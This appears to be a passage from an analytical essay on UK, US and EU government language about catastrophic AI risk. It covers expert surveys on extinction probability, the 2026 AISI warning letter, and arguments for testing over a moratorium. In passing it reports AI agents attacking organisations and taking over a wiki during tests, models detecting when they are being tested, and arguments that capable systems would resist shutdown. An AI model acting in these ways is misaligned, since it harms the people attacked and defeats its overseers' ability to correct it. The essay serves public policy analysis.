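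But by December 2025 the government had employed its own experts for two years, and loss of control had been an AISI priority from the start. Narayan could have told Parliament what AISI's staff thought. Narayan instead cited "many experts", which left it unclear whether the government agreed with them, so nobody could hold the government to a position.

Governments also pair risks with benefits. When Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, sent the *International AI Safety Report* to the chair of the Commons science committee in January 2025, his covering letter opened with the government's plan for growth and with AI's "incredible potential". There is a serious argument for this pairing, because safety supports growth for a great many products. A hospital, for example, won't buy a diagnostic tool that leaks patients' records, so making AI safer can also make it more profitable.

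Securing the benefits of AI and managing its risks conflict in the cases that matter most for a moratorium. Suppose a new model could speed up vaccine research by years but could also help a small group make a pathogen, and nobody knew how to remove one ability without the other. A promise to do both would not help a government decide whether the model should be released. The government would have to say how much benefit it was willing to give up for how much safety, which it can avoid doing by promising both.

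The promise of evidence dates from AISI's founding, when DSIT wanted to move the debate from speculation towards empirical science so that progress would not leave Britain and the world "caught off guard". Kyle took a similar line in a later letter to Parliament about the renamed institute. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that risks could come from "the models themselves". He conceded that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but concluded that the country could not ignore them.

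In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked how adequate the government considered current risk modelling for frontier AI. Narayan's answer of 5 March, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described AISI's work to make risk evaluation more rigorous. It also mentioned AI's potential for growth and said that safety research would give Britain "the best evidence available" in an uncertain situation, but it did not say whether current modelling was adequate.

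Governments have kept the promise of evidence in one sense, since they have paid for a great deal of testing and research, but they have not named a finding that would make them act. In the British papers and answers, ministers commit to research but not to any rule or halt, and they put off deciding how to respond to the results.

### National security in Washington, systemic risk in Brussels

American officials used to describe the danger in much the same way as the British. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks. It also covered models that could evade human control through deception.

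Under President Trump, the US government's focus shifted to national security and competition. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In the plan, it acknowledged that frontier models might create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It described most of the serious dangers as things an enemy might do with AI.

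That framing affects which policies look sensible. If the main danger is that China or a terrorist group will use powerful AI against the United States, then testing models for weapons knowledge helps, as does staying ahead, while a halt seems to help the rival. This reasoning doesn't apply to loss of control, because an American system that escaped its developer would be dangerous whoever was ahead, and racing could make an escape more likely.

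Trump has gone further in his own remarks, posting in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) presents the post as a rejection of international guardrails. His administration has acted more cautiously. The Star reported in May that the administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to Britain's approach, and the June executive order set up voluntary government access to the most capable models.

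Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the experts' sentence about extinction in September 2023, a month before Sunak did. EU lawmakers then chose a less dramatic term, "systemic risk", for the AI Act. The Act defines it as a risk that arises from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' wide reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

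The Act mentions extinction and loss of control in its recitals, the explanatory passages that help courts interpret a law, rather than in the definition. One recital repeats the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control almost word for word and adds the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply lists loss of control as a risk they must assess.

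Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model classed as posing "systemic risk" has to assess and reduce the risks, whether or not officials think extinction is likely. The duty therefore applies even while experts disagree, a problem the British phrasing does not address. Lawyers might find the term vague, and it covers harms of very different size, from mass discrimination to a permanent loss of human control, which the Act does not rank. The Act also measures harm by its effects in the EU, which is an odd way to assess a danger to everyone.

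### The warning of November 2026

The British government's language about AI risk changed abruptly at the end of November 2026. That autumn Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, was still describing the risks in terms of security. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes him acknowledging "risks to national security" in the Commons. He was answering questions after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, warned that AI might wipe out humanity within ten years.

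Then a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The next day, AISI's directors sent Burnham a letter. He asked them to publish it on Monday, when he was due to appear before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister.

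Henry de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. As a result, they wrote, recursive self-improvement had within a few months become a much nearer prospect. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They saw "no reliable evidence" that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

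Their clearest numbers are on hacking. AISI measures how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks that models can complete by themselves. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI had found this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

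If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, compared with about 5.3 if it doubles every five months. If models can handle one-hour tasks today, in two years they would handle eight-hour tasks at the slower pace and 28-hour tasks at the faster one.

These figures are good evidence that one dangerous ability is growing quickly, but weaker evidence about whether people can control AI. A model can become much better at hacking while people remain fully able to shut it down. Tests with a clear goal are also easier than attacks on a well-defended company, and a doubling time estimated from a few recent models can change with the next release. The directors' main conclusion also requires that abilities in general are speeding up and that methods of oversight are not keeping pace. The companies' use of AI for their own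 research is some evidence for the first claim. The support for the second is mostly a lack of evidence that current methods will work, rather than evidence that they will fail.

The directors hedged their conclusion accordingly. In a passage that Self (2026) quotes at length in *Burnham*, they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that "on the current course" AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with "potentially significant" consequences for harm. They did not predict that people would lose control, though a reader who saw only the headlines would probably expect a stronger claim than the one they made.

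AISI's directors told the prime minister that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of companies reaching recursive self-improvement, "may only become available once it is already under way". This was awkward for ministers, who had spent three years saying that they would act on evidence and had created AISI to provide it. If the directors are right, waiting for that evidence is itself risky. But a halt is not necessarily the right alternative, because the same uncertainty makes it hard to know when to impose one or what it should cover.

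Burnham's language was stronger than the directors'. He told the committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of AI systems. In the Prime Minister's Office's account, the tipping point is the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction. But according to ABC News, he also told the committee that "we're at the tipping point" where AI could become a technology that creates significant harm. Outsiders could in principle check the first claim, which is about how companies develop AI, but it would be hard to say when the world had passed the second tipping point, because that is a judgement about AI's overall effects.

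He also cited the attack on the DWP, saying its "speed and nature" suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. He said more AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. That could reflect a real surge, but the count also depends on how readily victims report attacks and how well they can tell that AI was involved. Either way, these are cases of people misusing AI, which support tougher cyber defences but add little to the case that AI systems are about to escape human control.

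Burnham kept some of the older habits. He attributed the conclusion he read out to the directors, and Lynch and Corbett (2026), in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, described the letter as "expert advice". But these experts run the government's own institute, and Burnham adopted their warning. He still paired risk with benefit, calling AI a potential "force for good" and telling the committee that it was not "all doom". Like Sunak in 2023, he said he did not want to be alarmist.

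Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, built on four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals. None of the four would by itself stop or slow development, though the first might if read strictly. A government could then refuse to allow any system that its developer could not reliably control, but Burnham did not say he read it that way.

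### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think governments talk about extreme risks too much. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil society organisations, trade unions and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity. They argued that the people most affected by AI had little place there, while ministers concentrated on remote dangers and on the companies that warned about them. They cited harms that were already happening, such as employers firing workers by algorithm. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made a similar point in London that week, asking whether a faulty algorithm that removes an elderly man from his health plan is not "existential for him".

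In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Glyn Moody (2026) argues that calling AI agents "rogue" makes them sound human and hides important questions. This warning is useful because, if an agent breaks into a website during a test, the word directs attention to the agent's supposed character and away from the people who gave it internet access. Moody also reports that OpenAI seems to have known for months about agents that had taken over a German-language wiki, and did not disclose it. This raises a question about the company's conduct that can be asked without a theory of machine rebellion.

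Some evidence goes against the claim that concern about existential risk crowds out concern about immediate harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes without making them less worried about immediate harms. However, the participants were members of the public, and ministers with fixed budgets and limited time have to choose which risks to address.

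AISI's history offers mixed evidence on this. Its work on bias ended when it was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, but ministers added a criminal misuse team, not research on extinction. It now chooses its research partly by the potential for "severe and widespread harm" and threats to national security, which can include harms already happening. The critics were right that the 2023 summit gave workers and consumers little room. Their argument is weaker if they mean that preparing for extreme risks must come at those people's expense. This is particularly so now that agents have attacked real people and organisations during tests, because such attacks are both a present harm and a warning about more capable systems.

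### Does cautious wording hide an emergency?

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that phrases such as "warrants close attention" make an urgent danger sound like a topic for further study. An opinion article in PoliticsHome argues that Britain must prepare in case even the developers of the most advanced systems cannot reliably control them. PauseAI says that AI poses "unacceptable risks of catastrophe", but British ministers have never described the risks in those terms.

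Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie concedes that the justification then relied heavily on abilities AI might have one day. By 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and the Chancellor had told banks to brace for a major security event. Ritchie argues that if the government was waiting for hypothetical abilities to become real, that has now happened. This seems right for hacking but is less clear for loss of control, where the evidence remains thinner and harder to interpret.

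A defender of the official wording can reply that ministers should not claim more than they know. A government that wrongly announced an emergency would find it harder to persuade people the next time. "Hide" is also a poor description, because British officials discussed an existential threat in public in 2023 and Burnham had the directors' letter published within a day of its date.

This reply works against the charge of concealment, but it doesn't explain why no binding rules followed. Uncertainty doesn't justify inaction when the possible loss is very large, as Sunak accepted in 2023 when he said that such risks would be incredibly serious however unlikely they were. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, but they know the price of the insurance, whereas governments disagree about how much would be lost by slowing or stopping AI development and how much safety would be gained.

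In a letter of 4 September 2026, published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers whether the government still considered AI companies' voluntary commitments sufficient after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, or whether it was considering legal requirements. A minister could answer that without saying how likely extinction is, and the answer would reveal more about the government's position than another cautious statement about what experts believe.

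## How far experts disagree about the risk, and why

British ministers say that "many experts" take loss of control seriously, which could mean a few famous scientists or most of the field. The best-known statement of the worry is the sentence about extinction that Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen quoted in 2023, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had published that May for people to sign. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the wording, which ranks the danger "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but not Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for their work on neural networks.

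The sentence contains no probability, so it gives little indication of how worried the signatories are. Surveys collect numerical estimates, but these depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the surveys that politicians and journalists cite most. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5%. A quarter of respondents gave it 0%, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

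The next survey, in autumn 2023, covered six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 respondents and a 15% response rate. The researchers repeated the question about outcomes and also gave random groups one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

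| What the 2023 survey asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines that outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

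The mean is so far above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, as in the table's second row. A journalist could accurately report the same data as "one in 20" or "one in six". The median better describes a typical researcher, while the mean makes more sense for someone who wants to pool the answers and has no reason to trust one respondent over another.

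The last row looks odd because extinction through a failure of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts got the same result in 2022, and suggests that a specific scenario may feel more likely than a general one.

### A claim in the House of Lords

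On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which "a majority assigned at least a 10% chance" to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

This is slightly wrong on the question that most respondents answered, since 48% is not a majority. It is defensible on the question about failure of control, where a median of 10% means at least half gave 10% or more, but only 162 people answered that question in 2022. He also left out the newer, larger survey from 2023, in which the 48% had fallen to 38% and only the question about control still had a majority, at 51.4%.

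The error doesn't weaken his argument much, because he went on to say that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation, and far more than half of the respondents gave a risk at least that high. It matters more as an example of how a range of answers gets reported as a fact about what "most researchers" believe.

### Do these numbers mean anything?

In the most extreme known case, the way the question was asked changed the answer by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%, while those who saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of about one in 15 million. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and have thought more about the subject, so the phrasing would probably affect their answers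 less, but the 5% is still not a precise measurement.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, instead complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions take the perspective of an "AI-doomer", because they ask respondents to assume machines that not every researcher expects. This is a fair objection to the question about long-run outcomes, but not to the three about extinction, which mention only "future AI advances" and drew answers that were no lower. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a related defence, that asking random groups different versions of a question is a way to check whether the wording changes the result.

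Low response rates are a harder problem. In 2023, 41% of respondents gave at least 10%. The share among everyone invited would be about 6% if none of the nonrespondents would have given such an answer, and over 90% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but people do self-select. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a lightly adapted version of the extinction question, three times the researchers' mean.

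### Newer surveys, from 2024 to 2026

University College London (UCL) surveyed more researchers than AI Impacts did, and got a result that looks very different. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, which came from about 4% of the 99,516 people invited. The paper's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. Overall, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

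The UCL team presents the 3% as a corrective to the focus on extinction. The figure shows that few researchers rank extinction first, but not that they think the risk is negligible. A researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. Another 4% named "alignment and control", which the team coded separately and which overlaps with loss of control. The team also argues that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain scientists are, but asking each person for only one worry hides their other worries.

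More recent results suggest greater concern, but none repeats the old questions on a comparable sample. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had asked what speed of global progress would make people most optimistic for humanity's future, and about 35% chose slower while 38% chose faster. The difference could reflect a real change of mind, but people may also answer a question about optimism differently from one about policy.

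National security specialists are worried too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* draws on a survey of 111 of them. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The accompanying release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, reports that 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept while continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The survey closed before the summer's incidents with runaway agents.

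The 2023 answers remain the standard comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used them as the human benchmark in November, when it asked 241 AI models the extinction question. The models' median answer was 10%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed much more closely than people do, but this probably adds little evidence, because they learned from largely overlapping text and their answers are not 241 independent judgments.

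### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

If experts disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long debate should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has tested this twice.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 people spent months predicting threats to humanity and trying to change each other's minds. Eighty were experts on various threats, and 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for AI experts and about 2% for superforecasters. The discussion had barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

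The institute then chose 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them debate for eight weeks in 2023. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The institute also asked both groups which developments before 2030 would change their minds. The question that best explained the gap was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but it explained only a small part, because the groups expected fairly similar things to happen by 2030.

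The two groups were also much closer about the distant future. The concerned group gave about a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or a severe collapse in human wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave about 30%. Many of the sceptics therefore saw some danger in powerful AI, but they expected it to take much longer and thought people would have time to adapt. The researchers concluded that most of the remaining disagreement came from different views of how the world works and of who carries the burden of proof.

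Superforecasters have earned some trust, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that they stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. But nobody has a track record on human extinction, and on AI, superforecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. In the 2022 tournament, they expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. Some worried forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. The group's median forecasts on AI research benchmarks were mostly right. That accuracy is a reason to take their timelines seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems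 will turn on people.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the May and June 2026 wave, which asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI remained a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. Both figures are conditional, so the experts' overall estimate also depends on how likely they think each scenario is.

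Smaller disasters are much less controversial, and forecasters nearly agree on the risk of AI accidents that governments have to plan for. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, although in 2022 other superforecasters had been more optimistic about extinction.

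### What the best-known experts argue

Hinton said in late 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. He argues that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. A baby can control its mother, but only because evolution gave her instincts that allow it, and nobody knows how to build an equivalent into a machine. In the Lords debate, the engineer Lord Tarassenko said Hinton believes the world is much closer to the "cliff edge" of superintelligence than many researchers think.

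Bengio is most worried about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. He wants developers to build systems that explain and predict but don't act, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to work on this. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that this work had made him considerably more optimistic about a technical fix, though companies would still have to adopt it.

In the passage that AI Impacts used in its survey, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that people can't specify everything they value, and that a capable system will push whatever they leave out to extremes. A system told to cut carbon dioxide as fast as possible, for instance, may shut down farming. It will also resist being switched off, because then it couldn't finish the task. His argument doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious or malicious. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain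 about what people want and therefore have a reason to ask.

LeCun thinks this gets both the technology and the timing wrong. As Lord Tarassenko summarises his view, language is only a small part of intelligence, the real world is complex and messy, and superintelligence is a long way off and won't be built on language models. LeCun also argues that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, so machines will lack it unless somebody puts it there, and that engineers will build in guardrails as they do for aircraft. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts his estimate of the risk below 0.01%, under the label "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI".

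Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, reject much of the framing. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories after the technology worked. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and think that audits, monitoring, access limits and ordinary security can keep people in charge. They don't deny that AI could do great harm, but they regard catastrophic misalignment as too speculative to justify drastic restrictions. They want governments to become better at withstanding harm from AI.

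Some of the strongest warnings now come from inside the companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, supported. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. AJ Bell quotes him saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that a former head of AI safety at the American institute now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

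Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives even higher figures. It notes that Geoffrey Irving, who has served as chief scientist of AISI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. This is his personal estimate and not the institute's, but it shows that at least one senior person there has been far more worried than any minister's wording suggests. Klainerman also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

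These numbers shouldn't be compared directly. Williams's figure is conditional on governments doing nothing, Hubinger's covers ten years, and Irving's has no time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe, and a person could sensibly give each a different probability.

Critics also suspect that these warnings were marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its staff gave them. I find this a weak explanation for a researcher's resignation, and Coxon explicitly denied it. But O'Donovan and colleagues are right that a financial stake is a reason for caution, because it could lead staff to exaggerate how powerful their product is or play down how dangerous it is.

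### Where the arguments diverge

Several moderate disagreements can combine into a huge one. Suppose a worried researcher thinks there is a 90% chance of superhuman AI this century, a 50% chance that it would have harmful aims, and a 50% chance that people would fail to correct it. Multiplying these gives 22.5%. A sceptic who says 50%, 5% and 5% gets 0.125%. I made these numbers up, but the results are close to the two groups' medians in the 2023 debate.

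Experts disagree about how fast AI capability will grow, and many researchers have doubted that current methods lead to human-level AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the main American AI association, in which 76% thought it unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce it. But forecasts of slow progress have held up poorly. In 2023 AI researchers thought AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of AI-produced mathematics, and *Le Monde*'s headline quoted a complaint that the company had "annihilated" a field of research.

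The implications for recursive self-improvement are less clear, because AI can do more of the research without setting off a sustained loop, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept that progress in the laboratory is fast and still expect slow effects outside it.

**Whether capable systems acquire harmful aims.** Most researchers don't dismiss Russell's argument. In a 2023 survey, 54% called the problem he describes very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But of eleven traits that some leading systems might have by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not. LeCun's reply that machines have no evolved drives addresses ambition for its own sake, but not Russell's point that seeking resources and avoiding shutdown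 are useful for almost any goal.

Experts disagree about whether people could correct problems with AI. The sceptics expect trouble to arrive in stages, so that an early disaster would frighten governments into acting. Some of the 2026 panel's forecasters gave this as their reason for doubting that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Those who are more worried reply that a system capable enough to be very dangerous might also hide the problem or act too fast for anyone to respond. I think the case for a halt depends most on this disagreement, because if mistakes are recoverable, governments can learn from them.

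Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate fire risk from past fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from tested theory, but there are no past cases or tested theory for estimating the risk from AI. Conitzer (2026) agrees in part, writing in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there aren't even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. But a government that lets development continue is also acting on a guess about the risk.

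Familiarity with the arguments explains some of the rest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned. Its author suggests that many highly skilled researchers haven't encountered the core ideas. That may be true, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, and a one-time survey can't separate the two explanations.

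### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing governments have to an agreed scientific summary of the risk. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, who could comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say over the text. The process resembles the one climate scientists use to report to governments, except that government delegates don't approve the summary line by line.

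The writers agree that general-purpose AI has become much better at mathematics, programming and working without supervision, while still failing at some tasks that look easy. They also agree that safeguards are improving but can be beaten, and that performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict behaviour afterwards. They report that some models can detect when they are being tested.

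The report says that experts differ widely on how likely a loss of control is. It describes early signs of the relevant abilities in existing systems, but at levels too low to let them escape human control. It also treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration in AI capabilities as all plausible by 2030. Bengio's team uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of having to decide before the facts are clear.

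This format clearly shows ministers which claims are disputed. It doesn't show how many experts hold each view or how good their reasons are, so a minister can still quote whichever half of a sentence suits the policy. It also goes out of date quickly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* relies on the report for the point that AI's difficulty with long, complex tasks left autonomous self-improvement uncertain. Nine months after publication, AISI's directors were already warning Burnham that autonomous self-improvement was much closer.

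## The governments' case for testing and research instead of a pause

British ministers rarely argue against an AI moratorium directly. They usually describe what they are doing instead, without explaining why they prefer it. The fullest example is a reply that Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister, gave in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, had asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI. She used neither "moratorium" nor "superintelligence" in her answer, which Hansard records in full.

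### What Baroness Lloyd said and what others supplied

Lloyd described the benefits of advanced AI for science, public services and growth, and said it had to remain "secure and controllable". She said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or 20 years, so the country needed "evidence-based foresight". Existing regulators, she said, would handle most AI at the point of use. She said AISI had tested more than 30 models and its findings were making models safer. It did this in close collaboration with the companies, which she called "the best way to proceed". She closed with Britain's ambition to lead the world in developing and deploying AI, which she said "will keep us safest of all".

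Before she spoke, several peers had given much blunter reasons that could easily be mistaken for the government's.

| Premise | Baroness Lloyd | Other speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will bring large benefits | Stated | Lord Patel cited research on proteins, energy and climate |
| Testing makes models safer | Stated | Lord Markham wanted almost unlimited spending on checking models |
| Existing regulators can govern most uses | Stated | Lord Tarassenko agreed for AI built for specific fields, but wanted new rules for general systems |
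| Britain is safer if it stays competitive | Stated | Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would get there first |
| Nobody could enforce a moratorium | Not stated | Lord Tarassenko said so, and Lord Patel said that moratoriums would not work |
| The United States would refuse to join | Not stated | Baroness Neville-Jones |

Lloyd's reply left out the premises needed to answer Lord Hunt. A government could accept everything she said and still propose a treaty. Under the treaty, it could keep testing existing models and leave medical software to the medicines regulator, and it would lose no ground to competitors because they would have stopped too. It would give up whatever benefits depend on more capable systems, but she didn't say how large those were.

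She also did not rule out a change in policy. Lord Stevenson, another Labour peer, asked her to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence, and she did not. She said that ministers were prepared to take further action but that she could not speculate about legislation. The government does not regard superintelligence as impossible, since Narayan had told Parliament in December 2025 that the possibility "must be taken seriously".

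### Evidence before restriction

Rishi Sunak made this argument most clearly on 26 October 2023. He said his government would not rush to regulate, as a point of principle, because it would always start from a presumption in favour of innovation. It would build its own ability to test models before writing laws.

A bad rule can burden companies without making anyone safer, and it can lead politicians to believe they have dealt with the problem. If a government had banned all training runs above a certain amount of computing power in 2023, for example, the ban might have stopped a harmless weather model while permitting a smaller model trained specifically for hacking.

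Lord Leong, who speaks for the government in the Lords, made a similar point in a debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). He said that without a shared scientific understanding of AI, governments risked "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". The International AI Safety Report describes this problem as the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened or be too late to prevent.

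Testing looks like a way out of the dilemma because it can produce evidence before an accident. If a laboratory test shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the government learns this before anybody falls ill. But the government gains from waiting only if the test reveals the danger, the result arrives early enough, and somebody acts on it.

The time available may be short. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Imagine that testers find a model halfway to some dangerous level of ability. At Kendall's pace they have four months before a model reaches it. If ministers respond with a bill that takes a year to become law, capabilities will have doubled three times by then and stand at four times the dangerous level. (AISI's own estimate of a doubling time under five months covers only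 hacking tasks, so the pace in other fields could be slower.)

The dilemma between halting too early on thin evidence and waiting too long therefore supports testing first only if warnings come in time, and AISI's directors told Andy Burnham in November that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might not. It doesn't automatically support a halt either. But waiting too long could be harder to correct, because a loss of control may be irreversible, while an unnecessary ban can be lifted after a few years, even if it has done some harm by then.

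In July 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that the government seemed to have a "wait and see" attitude, and added, "AI also sees, but it does not wait." The minister answered that the government would legislate where it needed to, but she did not say what would show that legislation was needed.

### Testing already makes models safer

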